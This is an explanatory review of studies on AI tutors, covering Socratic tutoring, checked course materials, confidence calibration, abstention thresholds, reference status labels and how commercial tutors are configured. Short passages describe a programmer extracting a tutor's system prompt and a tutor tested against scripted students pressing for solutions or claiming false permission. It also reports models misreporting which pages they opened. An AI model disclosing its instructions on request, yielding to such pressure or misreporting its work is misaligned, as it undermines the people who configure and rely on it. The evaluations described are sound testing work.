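In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) studied 66 students on a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. The students used one of two AI tutors, assigned at random, in three practical sessions over six weeks. One was a Socratic tutor that responded with questions about their reasoning. The other made them improve a poorly written request before it would help. In a three-week group project afterwards, 52 of the students used an ordinary course chatbot that gave neither kind of guidance.

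In the project, 13 of the 29 students who had used the Socratic tutor mostly asked the chatbot to help them understand something, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. The two groups had not differed in this way during the guided sessions. This is the most encouraging result for the phone-ban student because it shows what students chose to do after the guidance stopped. If she got into the habit of asking "What did the researchers measure?", she might ask it of any model she used.

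The numbers are small, though, and because every group had a tutor, it is hard to know whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the other tutor made them worse. The type of tutor had no direct effect on project groups' oral exam scores, although groups with more students who asked for help understanding scored higher than those with more students who mainly asked the tutor to fix errors. The Socratic group made larger gains in the last practical session, but it had started that session behind. Students rated the Socratic tutor as less helpful for learning.

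Students don't always keep the good habits a tool encourages. In an earlier study by members of the same team, *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), a structured interface improved how students wrote their requests, but the improvement disappeared once the structure was removed.

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences, then tested them without the tutor. After each attempt during the lesson, people saw the correct answer, read a general explanation, read an explanation of their own mistake, or worked with a Socratic tutor that asked questions until they corrected it. The tutor led people to the right equation after 64% of their errors.

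On harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the groups that read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and the group did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also spent 13 minutes on the session, about twice as long as the others. The others might have gained as much if they had spent that extra time practising. The test came straight afterwards, so it did not measure whether the benefit would last until next term. Despite the extra time, the Socratic group found the session less frustrating than those who read explanations did.

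The fence tutor stepped in after every attempt, without waiting for a question. Asher and colleagues contrast this with a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schools, in which students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made errors. If a tutor waits for the phone-ban student to ask whether her citation is sound, she may never ask. The fence tutor also had the correct equation from the start, whereas a tutor rarely has an equally certain answer to whether a study supports a claim. If it is wrong, its questions could lead her away from a sound reading.

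Momeni and Hoeber's study came closest to library research, but it did not take the support away. They asked 36 people to research an unfamiliar topic through a university library and Wikipedia in two sessions a week apart. Half got AI summaries of the sources they had saved, and could correct and fact-check those summaries. The others wrote their own notes. At the end of the second session, everyone wrote a short account of the topic.

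People with AI summaries got back into the task faster and covered more concepts. Those who wrote notes made richer connections between ideas and felt more certain of what they knew. Everyone kept their tool and continued searching in the second session, so the accounts don't show what either group would remember or could do alone. The differences are also tentative, with 18 people in each group, but they suggest that a tutor could summarise an article to remind the student what is in it and leave her to write down how it relates to her argument.

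### Having the instructor check first

In *Verified, not generated* (2026), Dang and Nguyen argue for a very different approach, in which someone competent checks the material before students see it. They use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate good AI output from bad before learning from it. This burden is heaviest for weaker students, who have the least of the knowledge, time and confidence that checking requires. Guiding them through the checks reduces the burden, but they still have to judge the output themselves.

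Dang and Nguyen studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, the lecturer used AI to turn the slides and readings into podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything, corrected what was vague or wrong, and put her name on it. The other half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. There were 85 students each year, and each half of the course was worth 50 marks on the exam.

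| Half of the course | Students below 30 marks, year before | Students below 30 marks, year with checked materials |
|---|---|---|
| With checked materials in the second year | 20 | 9 |
| Without them in either year | 6 | 16 |

An upper-second, the grade many British employers ask for, requires 30 marks out of 50. The share of students below that mark fell by 24.7 percentage points, after adjusting for the change in the other half of the course. Students gained 2.34 marks on average, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth.

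Nearly 50% of the 24.7 points comes from worse results in the half without the materials. The materials may have protected students from the effects of a hard year, or students may have spent their revision time on the half that had podcasts and neglected the other. The average gain also shrinks and loses statistical significance if the researchers leave out a handful of very low marks, although the effect at the boundary remains. Because no students received unchecked versions of the same materials, the gains could come from having extra study guides rather than from the checking. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge these limits.

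Students seemed to keep using their own judgement. One said the label "made me more critical, not less", because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions. This evidence comes from informal conversations with 36 students, whose trust depended on knowing the assistant. The researchers warn that students can still be reassured by a label after the checking behind it has become careless.

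Producing and checking the materials took about half an hour a week, two and a half hours in total, and would take no longer for 300 students. A lecturer could also check a reference list once for the whole class. If checking an article takes ten minutes, a shared list of twenty articles on phone bans would take a little over three hours. If 85 students each checked five articles themselves, they would spend about 71 hours between them, and many would do it badly.

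As with searching for sources, those 71 hours are wasted only if the course isn't meant to teach students how to check them. But a checked list doesn't help a student who picks her own topic or needs to find sources after she graduates.

A lecturer can combine the two approaches by providing a list of checked sources for the essay and setting a separate exercise on two or three articles with known weaknesses. The lecturer's notes on those articles would also give the tutor a reliable answer to guide students towards, like the one the fence tutor had.

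## Stating uncertainty more strongly to learners

Guiding a student through every check takes time, and a lecturer can't check every source in advance. An AI tutor could save some of that work by telling the student which references to doubt. Some people think a tutor should state its uncertainty more strongly than an assistant does, but "more strongly" can mean at least three things.

Suppose the tutor recalls an article on phone bans from training, and references of that kind turn out to be right 80% of the time. An assistant might give the reference without comment. A tutor could be more cautious in any of these ways:

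- It warns more often. It gives the reference, says that about one in five like it are wrong, and suggests searching for the title.
- It sounds less confident than the evidence warrants. It gives the reference but says the chance that it is right is only 50%.
- It declines to answer at a higher threshold. It gives only references that it is at least 90% sure of, so it leaves this one out and says so.

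A tutor that is 80% confident in a source can warn the student about it or decline to supply it and still be accurate about that confidence, but saying 50% misinforms the student, even if the intent is good.

### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the standard test: when a model states 45% confidence, it should be right 45 times in 100, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. The test needs many answers because a single reference is either right or wrong.

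If the tutor gives each of a hundred references a 50% chance of being right and 80 of them are right, its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too low. The phone-ban student may then throw away good articles. She also can't tell these references from ones that really do have a 50% chance of being right, which are the ones she most needs to check.

A student who uses the tutor for long enough may notice that its answers are right more often than its stated confidence implies. She can then add 30 points to each confidence figure, and the extra caution no longer affects her. It still misleads new students, whom it was meant to protect.

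To be useful, a tutor's confidence has to be calibrated and also higher for good references than for bad ones. A tutor that says "80%" about every reference, and is right about 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but the student still doesn't know which ones to check.

Many models already overstate their confidence. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%, where zero is perfect. They also describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots an extract from a news article and asked for details such as its headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies, and never declined to answer. That version of ChatGPT is old, but the task closely resembled supplying a reference.

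A model like that is more confident than it is accurate, so it should sound less confident with every user. But that is no reason for a tutor to go further and understate its confidence.

### A rule for declining to answer

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can therefore only gain by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages companies to build models that guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and scoring the replies as follows:

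- A right answer earns 1.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*).

Suppose the model's chance of being right is *c*. Its average score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which simplifies to (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *c* exceeds *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise respond "I don't know".

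A wrong answer loses 0.5/0.5 = 1 point when *t* = 0.5 and 0.75/0.25 = 3 points when *t* = 0.75. The 2025 paper lists the second penalty as 2, which must be a mistake, since its own formula gives 3. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also uses 3.

| Chance that a reference is right | Average score for giving it, *t* = 0.5 | Average score for giving it, *t* = 0.75 |
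|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 |

A reference that is 70% likely to be right meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. If the tutor has twenty like that, the phone-ban student gets about 14 good references and 6 bad ones at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold she gets none, which can protect her from errors but can also leave her with nothing to read.

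### Whether a tutor's threshold should be higher

Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the task and the user. But a rough calculation shows when a tutor would need a higher threshold than an assistant.

Suppose a wrong reference does four times as much harm as a right one does good if nobody notices it, and no harm if the user catches it. The average penalty for a wrong reference is then 4 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability that the user catches it. For an experienced researcher who catches three-quarters of wrong references, the penalty is 1, so the threshold should be 0.5. For a first-year student who catches a quarter, the penalty is 3 and the threshold should be 0.75. A quarter may be too high, since participants in Li and colleagues' 2025 statistics experiment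 reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors.

If a mistake would harm two people equally, the one who catches fewer mistakes should have the higher threshold, whether or not that person is a student.

But the harm may not be equal. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues treat "small mistakes helping students study" as less harmful than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. A first-year may lose a few marks over a false reference, whereas a researcher may have to correct a published article. If an unnoticed error harms the first-year only a third as much as the calculation above assumes, her penalty falls from 3 to 1, and her threshold is the same as the researcher's.

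The rule also scores silence as zero, which assumes that getting no answer doesn't hurt the user. A researcher who gets no answer can search a database, but a first-year student may not know how. If silence scores −0.5 for her and a wrong reference scores −3, the tutor should answer whenever *c* − 3(1 − *c*) is greater than −0.5, or when it is more than 62.5% sure. Her inexperience is therefore a reason to lower the threshold as well as a reason to raise it.

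In a library-skills exercise, withholding a reference might have some value because it makes the student search, but that reason applies however sure the tutor is of the reference.

The tutor can also help the student catch more errors by warning her clearly. If a warning led her to search for the title, raising her chance of catching a bad reference from a quarter to three-quarters, the penalty would fall from 3 to 1 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. The tutor could then give her the doubtful references with a warning, and she would keep the good ones. This works less well for unsupported citations, which a title search doesn't expose.

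### Whether models follow a threshold

A company could write a confidence threshold for answering into a tutor's instructions, but the model might not follow it. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but when wrong answers were penalized by 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

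Smaller models can appear to follow a threshold for answering when they don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have risen.

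The wording had a huge effect and the number had almost none. A company that looked only at the 91% might think its tutor had become suitably careful, when it had mostly become reluctant to answer. To tell the difference, the company would have to try several thresholds and see whether the tutor's decisions changed.

Training seems to work better than instructions alone. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow whatever accuracy target the user states. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

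Earlier attempts had failed, according to He and colleagues, because of how the usual training method scales scores. It generates several answers to the same question, scores them, and divides the differences between the scores by how spread out they are. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, a strict target widens the gap between their scores, but the division cancels this out, so the model gets the same training signal as it would from a lenient target. He and colleagues removed the division, then gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that a few very large penalties would not dominate the training.

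A company could instead leave the decision to separate software that estimates how likely each answer is to be right. When Moon adjusted such software's estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, it did worse than the plain "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A cut-off that works for references in computer science might similarly fail in education research. None of these experiments involved references, so a company would need to test its tutor on those directly.

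### Warnings on every answer

The easiest way to state uncertainty more strongly is to attach the same warning to every answer, regardless of how reliable the answer is. Three experiments with learners tested warnings roughly like this.

After their work on chatbot errors, Li and colleagues ran a quasi-experimental study, published in 2026, of science and mathematics learners. One version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, and another gave shorter answers. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the version that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

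The warning may have had those mixed effects because it also put people off right answers. A learner who gives up on a doubtful explanation gains only if she finds a better one elsewhere. The same could happen with references. A warning might lead the phone-ban student to avoid a false article, but also to ignore three good ones and never replace them.

Shorter answers helped learners notice errors in logic, but did not lead them to use other resources more. A tutor could therefore benefit from saying less about each reference it supplies. If it summarises an article in one sentence, a student may more easily see that a study of attention can't show that exam results rose, though she would still need some other reason to open the article.

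*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, an earlier classroom experiment by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, looked at what happens when a tutor's advice is often bad. In spring 2024, 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone, then revised their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor ended every reply with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to double-check the analysis.

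The tutor handled the question poorly. After using it, students scored an average of 0.10 lower out of 1, but their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | With disclaimers | Without | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mark, out of 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Number of answer options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

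The disclaimers may have limited the damage, but the difference in marks falls just short of statistical significance. Most clearly, students wrote longer messages, perhaps because the disclaimers prompted them to explain their reasoning. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort precaution and warn that the effect may wear off.

Because so much of the advice was bad, almost anything that made students trust the tutor less would have raised their marks. The experiment can't show what a disclaimer does when 19 of 20 references are good. Students' comments also suggest that many would rather not do the checking themselves. They asked for guaranteed reliability, citations to the course material and a confidence figure for each answer, and one wanted the tutor to be responsible for any mistakes.

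A warning can even lead students to ask the same tutor for more help. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study in which 252 school students each used one of two versions of a mathematics tutor. The only difference was that one version warned that the tutor might make mistakes. Students who saw the warning asked for significantly more hints.

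Those hints came from the system they had just been warned about. The warning may have made them more careful or just less sure of themselves, and asking for more hints doesn't mean they learned more. The phone-ban student might likewise ask the tutor "Are you sure this article exists?" when she could look in the library catalogue. A warning about references should therefore name a place other than the tutor to check them.

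### How people read expressions of uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated tutor can mislead a student who interprets its words differently than intended. Ulmer and colleagues review research finding that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Their interpretation also depends on the subject. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even if the two are equally common.

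People also hedge to be polite. A lecturer who writes "you might have misread this article" often means the student did misread it. A student used to such comments could take a tutor's "this reference might be wrong" as politeness.

People misread "likely" in the opposite direction. Chatbots use it to mean about 80%, but people take it to mean 65%, according to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), which points to work by the researcher Mayank Kejriwal. If students read it the same way, a tutor that is 80% sure and says "likely" already sounds less sure than it is. Choosing a weaker word to protect them would make it sound even less sure.

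A number is harder to misread, but people can still disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about factuality indicators, which are labels, percentages or source icons that help people judge whether an AI answer is true. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

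Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with source icons, with one of several signs of high or low confidence, or with no indicator. Participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

Answers marked as high confidence received an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence received 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the confidence marking influenced people roughly as much as whether the answer was right, and neither influenced them much. Even answers marked as low confidence were rated, on average, on the accurate side of the scale, so people may take a warning less seriously than its designer intends.

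Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. But trust fell further when a wrong answer had a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that conservative indicators may be preferable.

The best argument for having a tutor understate its confidence is that a student who feels betrayed by one false reference may ignore the next twenty. But a tutor that is 80% sure a reference is correct doesn't have to say 50%. It can avoid unjustified high confidence by being calibrated, or by requiring more evidence before it uses words such as "certain".

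The participants were not students doing coursework. They saw only one screenshot and had nothing to decide. A student with an essay to hand in might read more carefully. She would also see many references, so she might learn over time what the labels mean.

### A status for each reference

A tutor can avoid some of these problems by telling the student how it obtained a reference, using a status such as "opened and read", "found but not opened" or "recalled". These phrases are harder to misread than "likely" because they describe events. The search software can record whether the model opened a page, so the status doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence. The software should also attach the status, because the model could mislabel references.

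Suppose the student is working on a longer essay and the tutor gives her twenty references. The tutor has read fifteen of them, found three without opening them, and listed two from memory. One of the twenty is bad, but neither she nor the tutor knows how many are bad or which.

| What the tutor does | Checks if the bad reference is an invented article | Checks if it is a real article that doesn't support the claim |
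|---|---|---|
| Gives a blanket warning | 20 title searches | 20 articles to read |
| Understates its confidence in every reference | 20 title searches | 20 articles to read |
| Gives a status for each reference | 2 title searches | 5 articles to read first, then 15 more to be certain |
| Leaves out what it recalled | None, but she may lose a good article | 18 articles to read |

The status labels save the most work when the bad reference is an invented article. It is almost certainly one of the two the tutor recalled, since search engines rarely return pages that never existed. At a minute per search, the student can check those two in two minutes, while a blanket warning would leave her twenty minutes of checking, so she is much more likely to check when she has the labels.

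The recalled references seem worth including, even though leaving them out would save two minutes of searching. If one of them is bad, the other is good, and it might be the best article on the list.

The labels are less helpful for finding an unsupported citation. At ten minutes per article, checking all twenty takes three hours and twenty minutes. If the student is willing to read only five, a blanket warning leaves her to pick them at random, with a 25% chance of including the unsupported one. With the labels, she can read the five that the tutor hasn't opened. This raises her chance to 60% if 60% of unsupported citations are in that group, but leaves it at 25% if only 25% are.

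We can't assume that the share is high. Models misreport pages they have opened, and a student may take "opened and read" to mean that the tutor has verified the claim, as Warren and colleagues' interviewee did with "high confidence". A better label might be "opened and read, but check that it supports your sentence". The tutor could also quote the passage it relied on, as several interviewees wanted, so that the student can compare it with the sentence it is meant to support before deciding whether to read the whole article.

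The student also learns little from labels that are nearly all the same. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study of research reports, one model opened 19% of the pages it cited and another opened 2%. At those rates, a list of twenty references would have about four marked "opened and read", or none, so the labels would in effect be a blanket warning. A company that adopts them has to make its tutor open more of the articles, and say so when a paywall lets it read only the summary.

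The labels can't show doubt about a particular claim, such as whether an article's results apply to all pupils or only the weakest. The model needs some estimate of its own reliability to do that. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train models to flag individual uncertain claims instead of rating the answer as a whole. But such flags can have the same drawback as general warnings. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on the model when it was wrong but also reject more of its correct answers.

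Status labels would be as useful in an assistant as in a tutor. Beside each reference it gives from memory, a tutor might also explain how to search for the title in the library catalogue, though the student will probably need that explanation only the first few times.

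## What deployed tutors do and how their behaviour is set

Students can't benefit from labels such as "recalled" or "opened and read" until a company builds them. The companies behind the main AI tutors explain at length how their products guide students through problems, but they have published little about how those products handle requests for references.

### What the makers say about sources

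Study mode in ChatGPT asks guiding questions, explains a topic in layers, quizzes the student and can work from her uploaded notes or slides. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in autumn 2026, has no rule on supplying references. OpenAI warns there that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and advises students to double-check important information for homework. The phone-ban student could get five references or a question about her search terms, and either would be consistent with the description.

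Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. In *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?*, Khan Academy tells students to also check textbooks, class materials or other trusted resources, and it counts having Khanmigo complete an assignment as misuse. Khan Academy doesn't say there whether having Khanmigo supply a list of five articles would count.

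Anthropic sells universities a package called Claude for Education, which includes a learning mode. In *Navigating AI in education together*, a 2025 web page, Anthropic says the mode guides discovery rather than answering directly. It also tells lecturers they can "synthesize research with rigorous citations". The University of Pittsburgh offers staff and students the same service, according to its autumn 2026 page *Claude for Education*, so students get both learning mode and a research feature that searches the web and writes reports "with reliable citations".

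A student at Pittsburgh could therefore plan her search in learning mode, then ask the research feature for a finished report on phone bans. Offering both may be consistent, since university libraries also teach search classes and find articles for people who ask. The word "reliable" is harder to defend, since Onweller and colleagues found that research reports written by models often cite pages that don't support their claims.

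Google launched guided learning in its Gemini app in August 2025 to help users work through a question step by step, much like study mode. Google also offers NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user chooses and links its statements to the supporting passages. In April 2025 Google added a feature to NotebookLM that finds up to ten web sources on a topic and briefly explains why each is relevant, which would give the phone-ban student almost exactly the list she asked for.

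Some universities use tutors that base their answers on course materials, such as BLADE. The company Nectir lets instructors build similar assistants from their own files and decide whether students see which files an answer came from. When the instructor turns this on, students see up to five files and the most relevant sections of each. If the assistant can search the web, it always shows the links. Nectir warns that its file sources are "not for copy/pasting into a bibliography".

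According to Nectir, an answer with no sources probably came from the model's own knowledge. The absence of sources is therefore close to a "recalled" label, but only if the instructor has turned the file list on. With the list off, the phone-ban student can't tell whether an answer is based on her lecturer's readings or on the model's memory.

None of these descriptions includes a rule that the tutor should withhold references. A lecturer who wants such a rule would probably have to write it.

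### Written instructions

The quickest way to turn an assistant into a tutor is to give it written instructions before the student's first message. OpenAI built study mode this way, according to *Introducing study mode* (2025). It chose instructions because it could change them quickly in response to feedback, and accepted that the behaviour would be inconsistent across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its models later.

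For *OpenAI* (2025), a blog post about the launch of study mode, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to print its instructions. He got the same text using several approaches, so it is probably genuine. The extract he published tells the model to find out the student's goals and level, build on what she knows, and guide her with questions and hints. It also says, in capitals, "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM," and forbids the model from answering homework questions.

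The extract doesn't mention sources, so the model has to work out whether finding them is part of the student's work. In a library-skills exercise it is, but in the phone-ban essay it arguably isn't. The instructions suggest asking about her goals, but they don't settle whether to supply the articles if she replies that she needs five for an essay. The extract also has no rule about checking that a reference exists. The text dates from July 2025, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

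A rule on references could be short, but getting the model to follow it is harder than writing it. A lecturer might write, "If the assignment tests searching, suggest search terms and databases, and give references only after the student has tried a search. Otherwise give references, and say which ones you opened."

### How well instructions hold

For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that teachers in higher education had set up with written instructions. They excluded 826 in which the teachers or their colleagues were testing the chatbots, and analysed the other 900, in which the intended users, mostly students, talked to 35 of the chatbots. An AI model compared each conversation with the teacher's instructions and looked for 29 kinds of failure. On a sample of 45 conversations, its judgments agreed closely with those of two researchers.

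The chatbots skipped a step the teacher required in 53.8% of the conversations, broke an explicit restriction in 16.6%, and gave incorrect content in 10.1%. If a lecturer told a chatbot to ask the phone-ban student for their search terms before suggesting articles, that would be a required step, the kind of instruction the chatbots most often failed to follow.

The 53.8% figure may overstate the problem. A conversation counts as a failure even if the chatbot skipped only one step, and half the conversations lasted about three minutes or less, so some students may have left before the chatbot reached the later steps. Five chatbots also accounted for more than half the conversations, so a few badly written sets of instructions could raise the figure considerably.

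Chatbots gave the answer away too early in only 8.6% of the conversations, or about 77. By the published figures, one chatbot accounted for roughly 61 of these, giving the answer away too early in 54% of its 113 conversations. The rate for the other 34 chatbots together was about 2%. This low rate seems to be only limited evidence of successful withholding, because many of them had little to withhold. Only eight of the 35 chatbots used the platform's setting that discourages direct answers, and 13 existed mainly to provide information.

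Only two of the 35 chatbots dealt with library skills or information literacy, and none of the 29 failures is specifically about references. The study shows that models often skip steps in a teacher's plan, but not how often they would break a rule on references.

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the most common failures without changing the teachers' instructions. They had the model list what the teacher expected of the student and introduce itself at the start, and they gave it six extra instructions before each reply, one for each failure they wanted to reduce. They randomly assigned 200 American college students to chatbots with or without these additions. The students played the part of the intended user for at least three minutes.

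| Failure | Original chatbots | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gives too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asks several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Breaks a restriction | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gives incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Doesn't explain its role at the start | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gives the answer too early (not one of the six) | 6.0% | 9.8% |

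The average number of these six failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, a drop of 65%. Nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from shorter messages and fewer questions at once. The chatbots still skipped a required step in about a third of the conversations.

Early answers became more common, but with 100 students in each group, a rise of this size could easily be due to chance. If the rise is real, a tutor limited to a few short questions may instead give the student what she asked for. Anyone who wants a tutor to withhold references should therefore test directly whether it does. The researchers did not measure learning, and the students had little reason to push for an answer because none of their own coursework was at stake.

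Teachers may also struggle to put what they want into words. For *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 American middle school teachers about an hour to set up and test a chatbot each. The teachers described its purpose in one box and its rules in another. An AI model then rated the replies in the teachers' own test chats. By its ratings, 24 of the 27 chatbots adequately answered the messages they received, 19 followed their rules, and 16 fit their stated purpose.

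The score for purpose may be too low, because a reply had to cover most of the stated purpose to pass, and a good answer to one question often won't. But the teachers did have trouble with the form. Some found the labels unclear or wanted ready-made templates, and some ran out of space to describe the purpose. A template could ask about references, such as whether the chatbot should supply them at once or after the student has searched. Otherwise, a science teacher thinking about explanations may never consider this.

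### Training a model to teach

A company can also train a model to teach, so that its behaviour depends less on written instructions. Google did this with LearnLM, which it tested with the education company Eedi in British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through mathematics questions online. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Some chats were with a human tutor. In the rest, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

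Human tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged or with one or two characters changed, and later found five factual errors. Pupils who had LearnLM's help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those with hints. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so it may be no better.

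The trial doesn't show how much the special training contributed. The model also had instructions to ask Socratic questions, along with the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely mistake. No group used an ordinary model with the same instructions and supervision. Nobody in the trial asked for references. A tutor helping the phone-ban student also won't have a ready-made explanation of what is wrong with her search.

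The human tutors' edits may be more relevant to references. They most often edited to adjust the pace (44% of cases), so that pupils didn't become exasperated. LearnLM sometimes kept asking pupils to explain an answer after they had understood it and wanted to move on. An AI tutor that keeps questioning the phone-ban student about her search terms could annoy her in the same way, and usually no human would be there to stop it.

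Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. The same model can therefore teach or simply complete the task, and something must still determine which it does.

### Checking each reply

A developer can also have other software check the model's replies before the student sees them. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for two university programming courses that works roughly like this:

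1. An ordinary program looks at the student's record and sets the most help she can have on an eight-step scale, from encouragement to a full solution. It never reads her messages, so she can't talk it into raising the limit.
2. The model drafts a reply within that limit.
3. Another program scans the draft and removes any solution code.
4. If the reply is risky, a second AI model compares it with the limit and can have the tutor rewrite it.

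Pisan tested the tutor with scripted characters, including one who kept demanding the code and one who claimed that a teaching assistant had given permission. The tutor met all its targets, including keeping at least 95% of replies within the limit under pressure and having no more than 5% of replies to honest requests revised. The second matters because a tutor that blocks honest requests may drive students to general chatbots. No students took part, so the test can't show whether they would learn more.

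The same design could work for references. A program can recognise a link, a DOI or the layout of a reference at least as easily as it recognises code. It would have more trouble with a sentence such as "see what Beland and Murphy found in English schools", which identifies the article without being formatted like a reference. Pisan's code detector also misses solutions written in plain prose, which is one reason for the second model.

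One of Pisan's rules would need to change. The tutor usually gives students less help as they master a topic, but competent searchers should get their references sooner.

### How a system knows it is serving a learner

The simplest signal is the student turning on study mode. This respects her choice, but the students who use it are mostly those who already want to learn that way. If her essay is due tomorrow, she can leave it off, or turn it off mid-conversation when she gets tired of questions.

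Some universities can make study mode compulsory for accounts on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for institutions. But the requirement doesn't cover conversations in Projects or custom chatbots, and students can also use a personal account. Nor is it possible to tell from a school account what assignment a request is for. At the University of Pittsburgh, a professor, a doctoral student and a first-year could all use the same Claude service to ask for articles on phone bans.

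**Age.** In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would automatically give a different version of ChatGPT to people who say they are 13 to 17 or who seem to be under 18 according to its software. Teenagers or their parents can schedule hours when new chats start in study mode. The age estimates can be wrong, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains how adults placed in the teen version can verify their age. Even a perfect estimate would identify a fourteen-year-old with the phone-ban question but not most undergraduates, because they are 18 or older.

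ChatGPT for Teens tries to recognise when a teenager is using it to take a shortcut on an assignment, and then suggests study mode. This may work well for a pasted worksheet, but a request for five articles on phone bans is worded the same whatever the articles are for.

When few requests for articles come from students who need to practise searching, even fairly accurate software will redirect many people who don't. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of every 1,000 requests come from students whose assignment tests searching. The software correctly flags 80 of these, but also wrongly flags 15% of the other 900. It would then send 80 students to practise searching, along with 135 people who should have received their references.

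*Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) describes a tutor that follows the teaching calendar of a data science course at the London School of Economics. The tutor takes account of the skills students are working on and the stage of the assignment, and holds back material the course hasn't introduced yet. A similar tutor could withhold references during an exercise on finding sources in week five and supply them for the essay in week eight.

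The calendar tutor still made mistakes, such as justifying a choice that the student was supposed to justify herself. Cardoso-Silva doesn't yet know whether students learned more with it. Of 103 students on the course, 47 shared at least one chat with the tutor for research, and some may have used other AI models. A lecturer would also have to keep the calendar up to date.

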